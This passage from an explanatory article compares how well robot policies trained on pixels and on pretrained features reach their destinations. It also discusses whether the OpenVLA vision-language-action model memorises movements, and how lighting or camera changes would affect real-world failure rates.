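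Across 594 runs, policies that learned from pixels reached their destination 40 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than a policy with no camera image. Policies with the best pretrained features reached it 70 per cent of the time. The pixel policies had evidently learned nothing from their images that was still useful in a real building. Pretrained features also outperformed domain randomisation in simulation, but Chen and colleagues did not test domain randomisation on the physical robot.

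*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenVLA in work with a real UR5 industrial arm. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on its training data, but further tests showed that this accuracy depended only weakly on the images. The robustness check used a recorded episode, not a moving arm, but like the simulated tests, it raises the concern that the model may be memorising movements.

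These are laboratory tests, and none of the studies gives a failure rate for robots in everyday use. A benchmark average can't replace one, because it depends on how often the designers include each change. If 90 per cent of a robot's working time looked like its training, 9 per cent had unfamiliar lighting and 1 per cent had a displaced camera, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed about 96 per cent of the time, based on the success rates that Fei and colleagues measured. If somebody knocked the camera and nobody noticed, the success rate would be 60 per cent until the camera was back in place. To estimate the true failure rate, an operator would have to record how often the lighting, background and camera position change at work, and how often the robot fails after each change.
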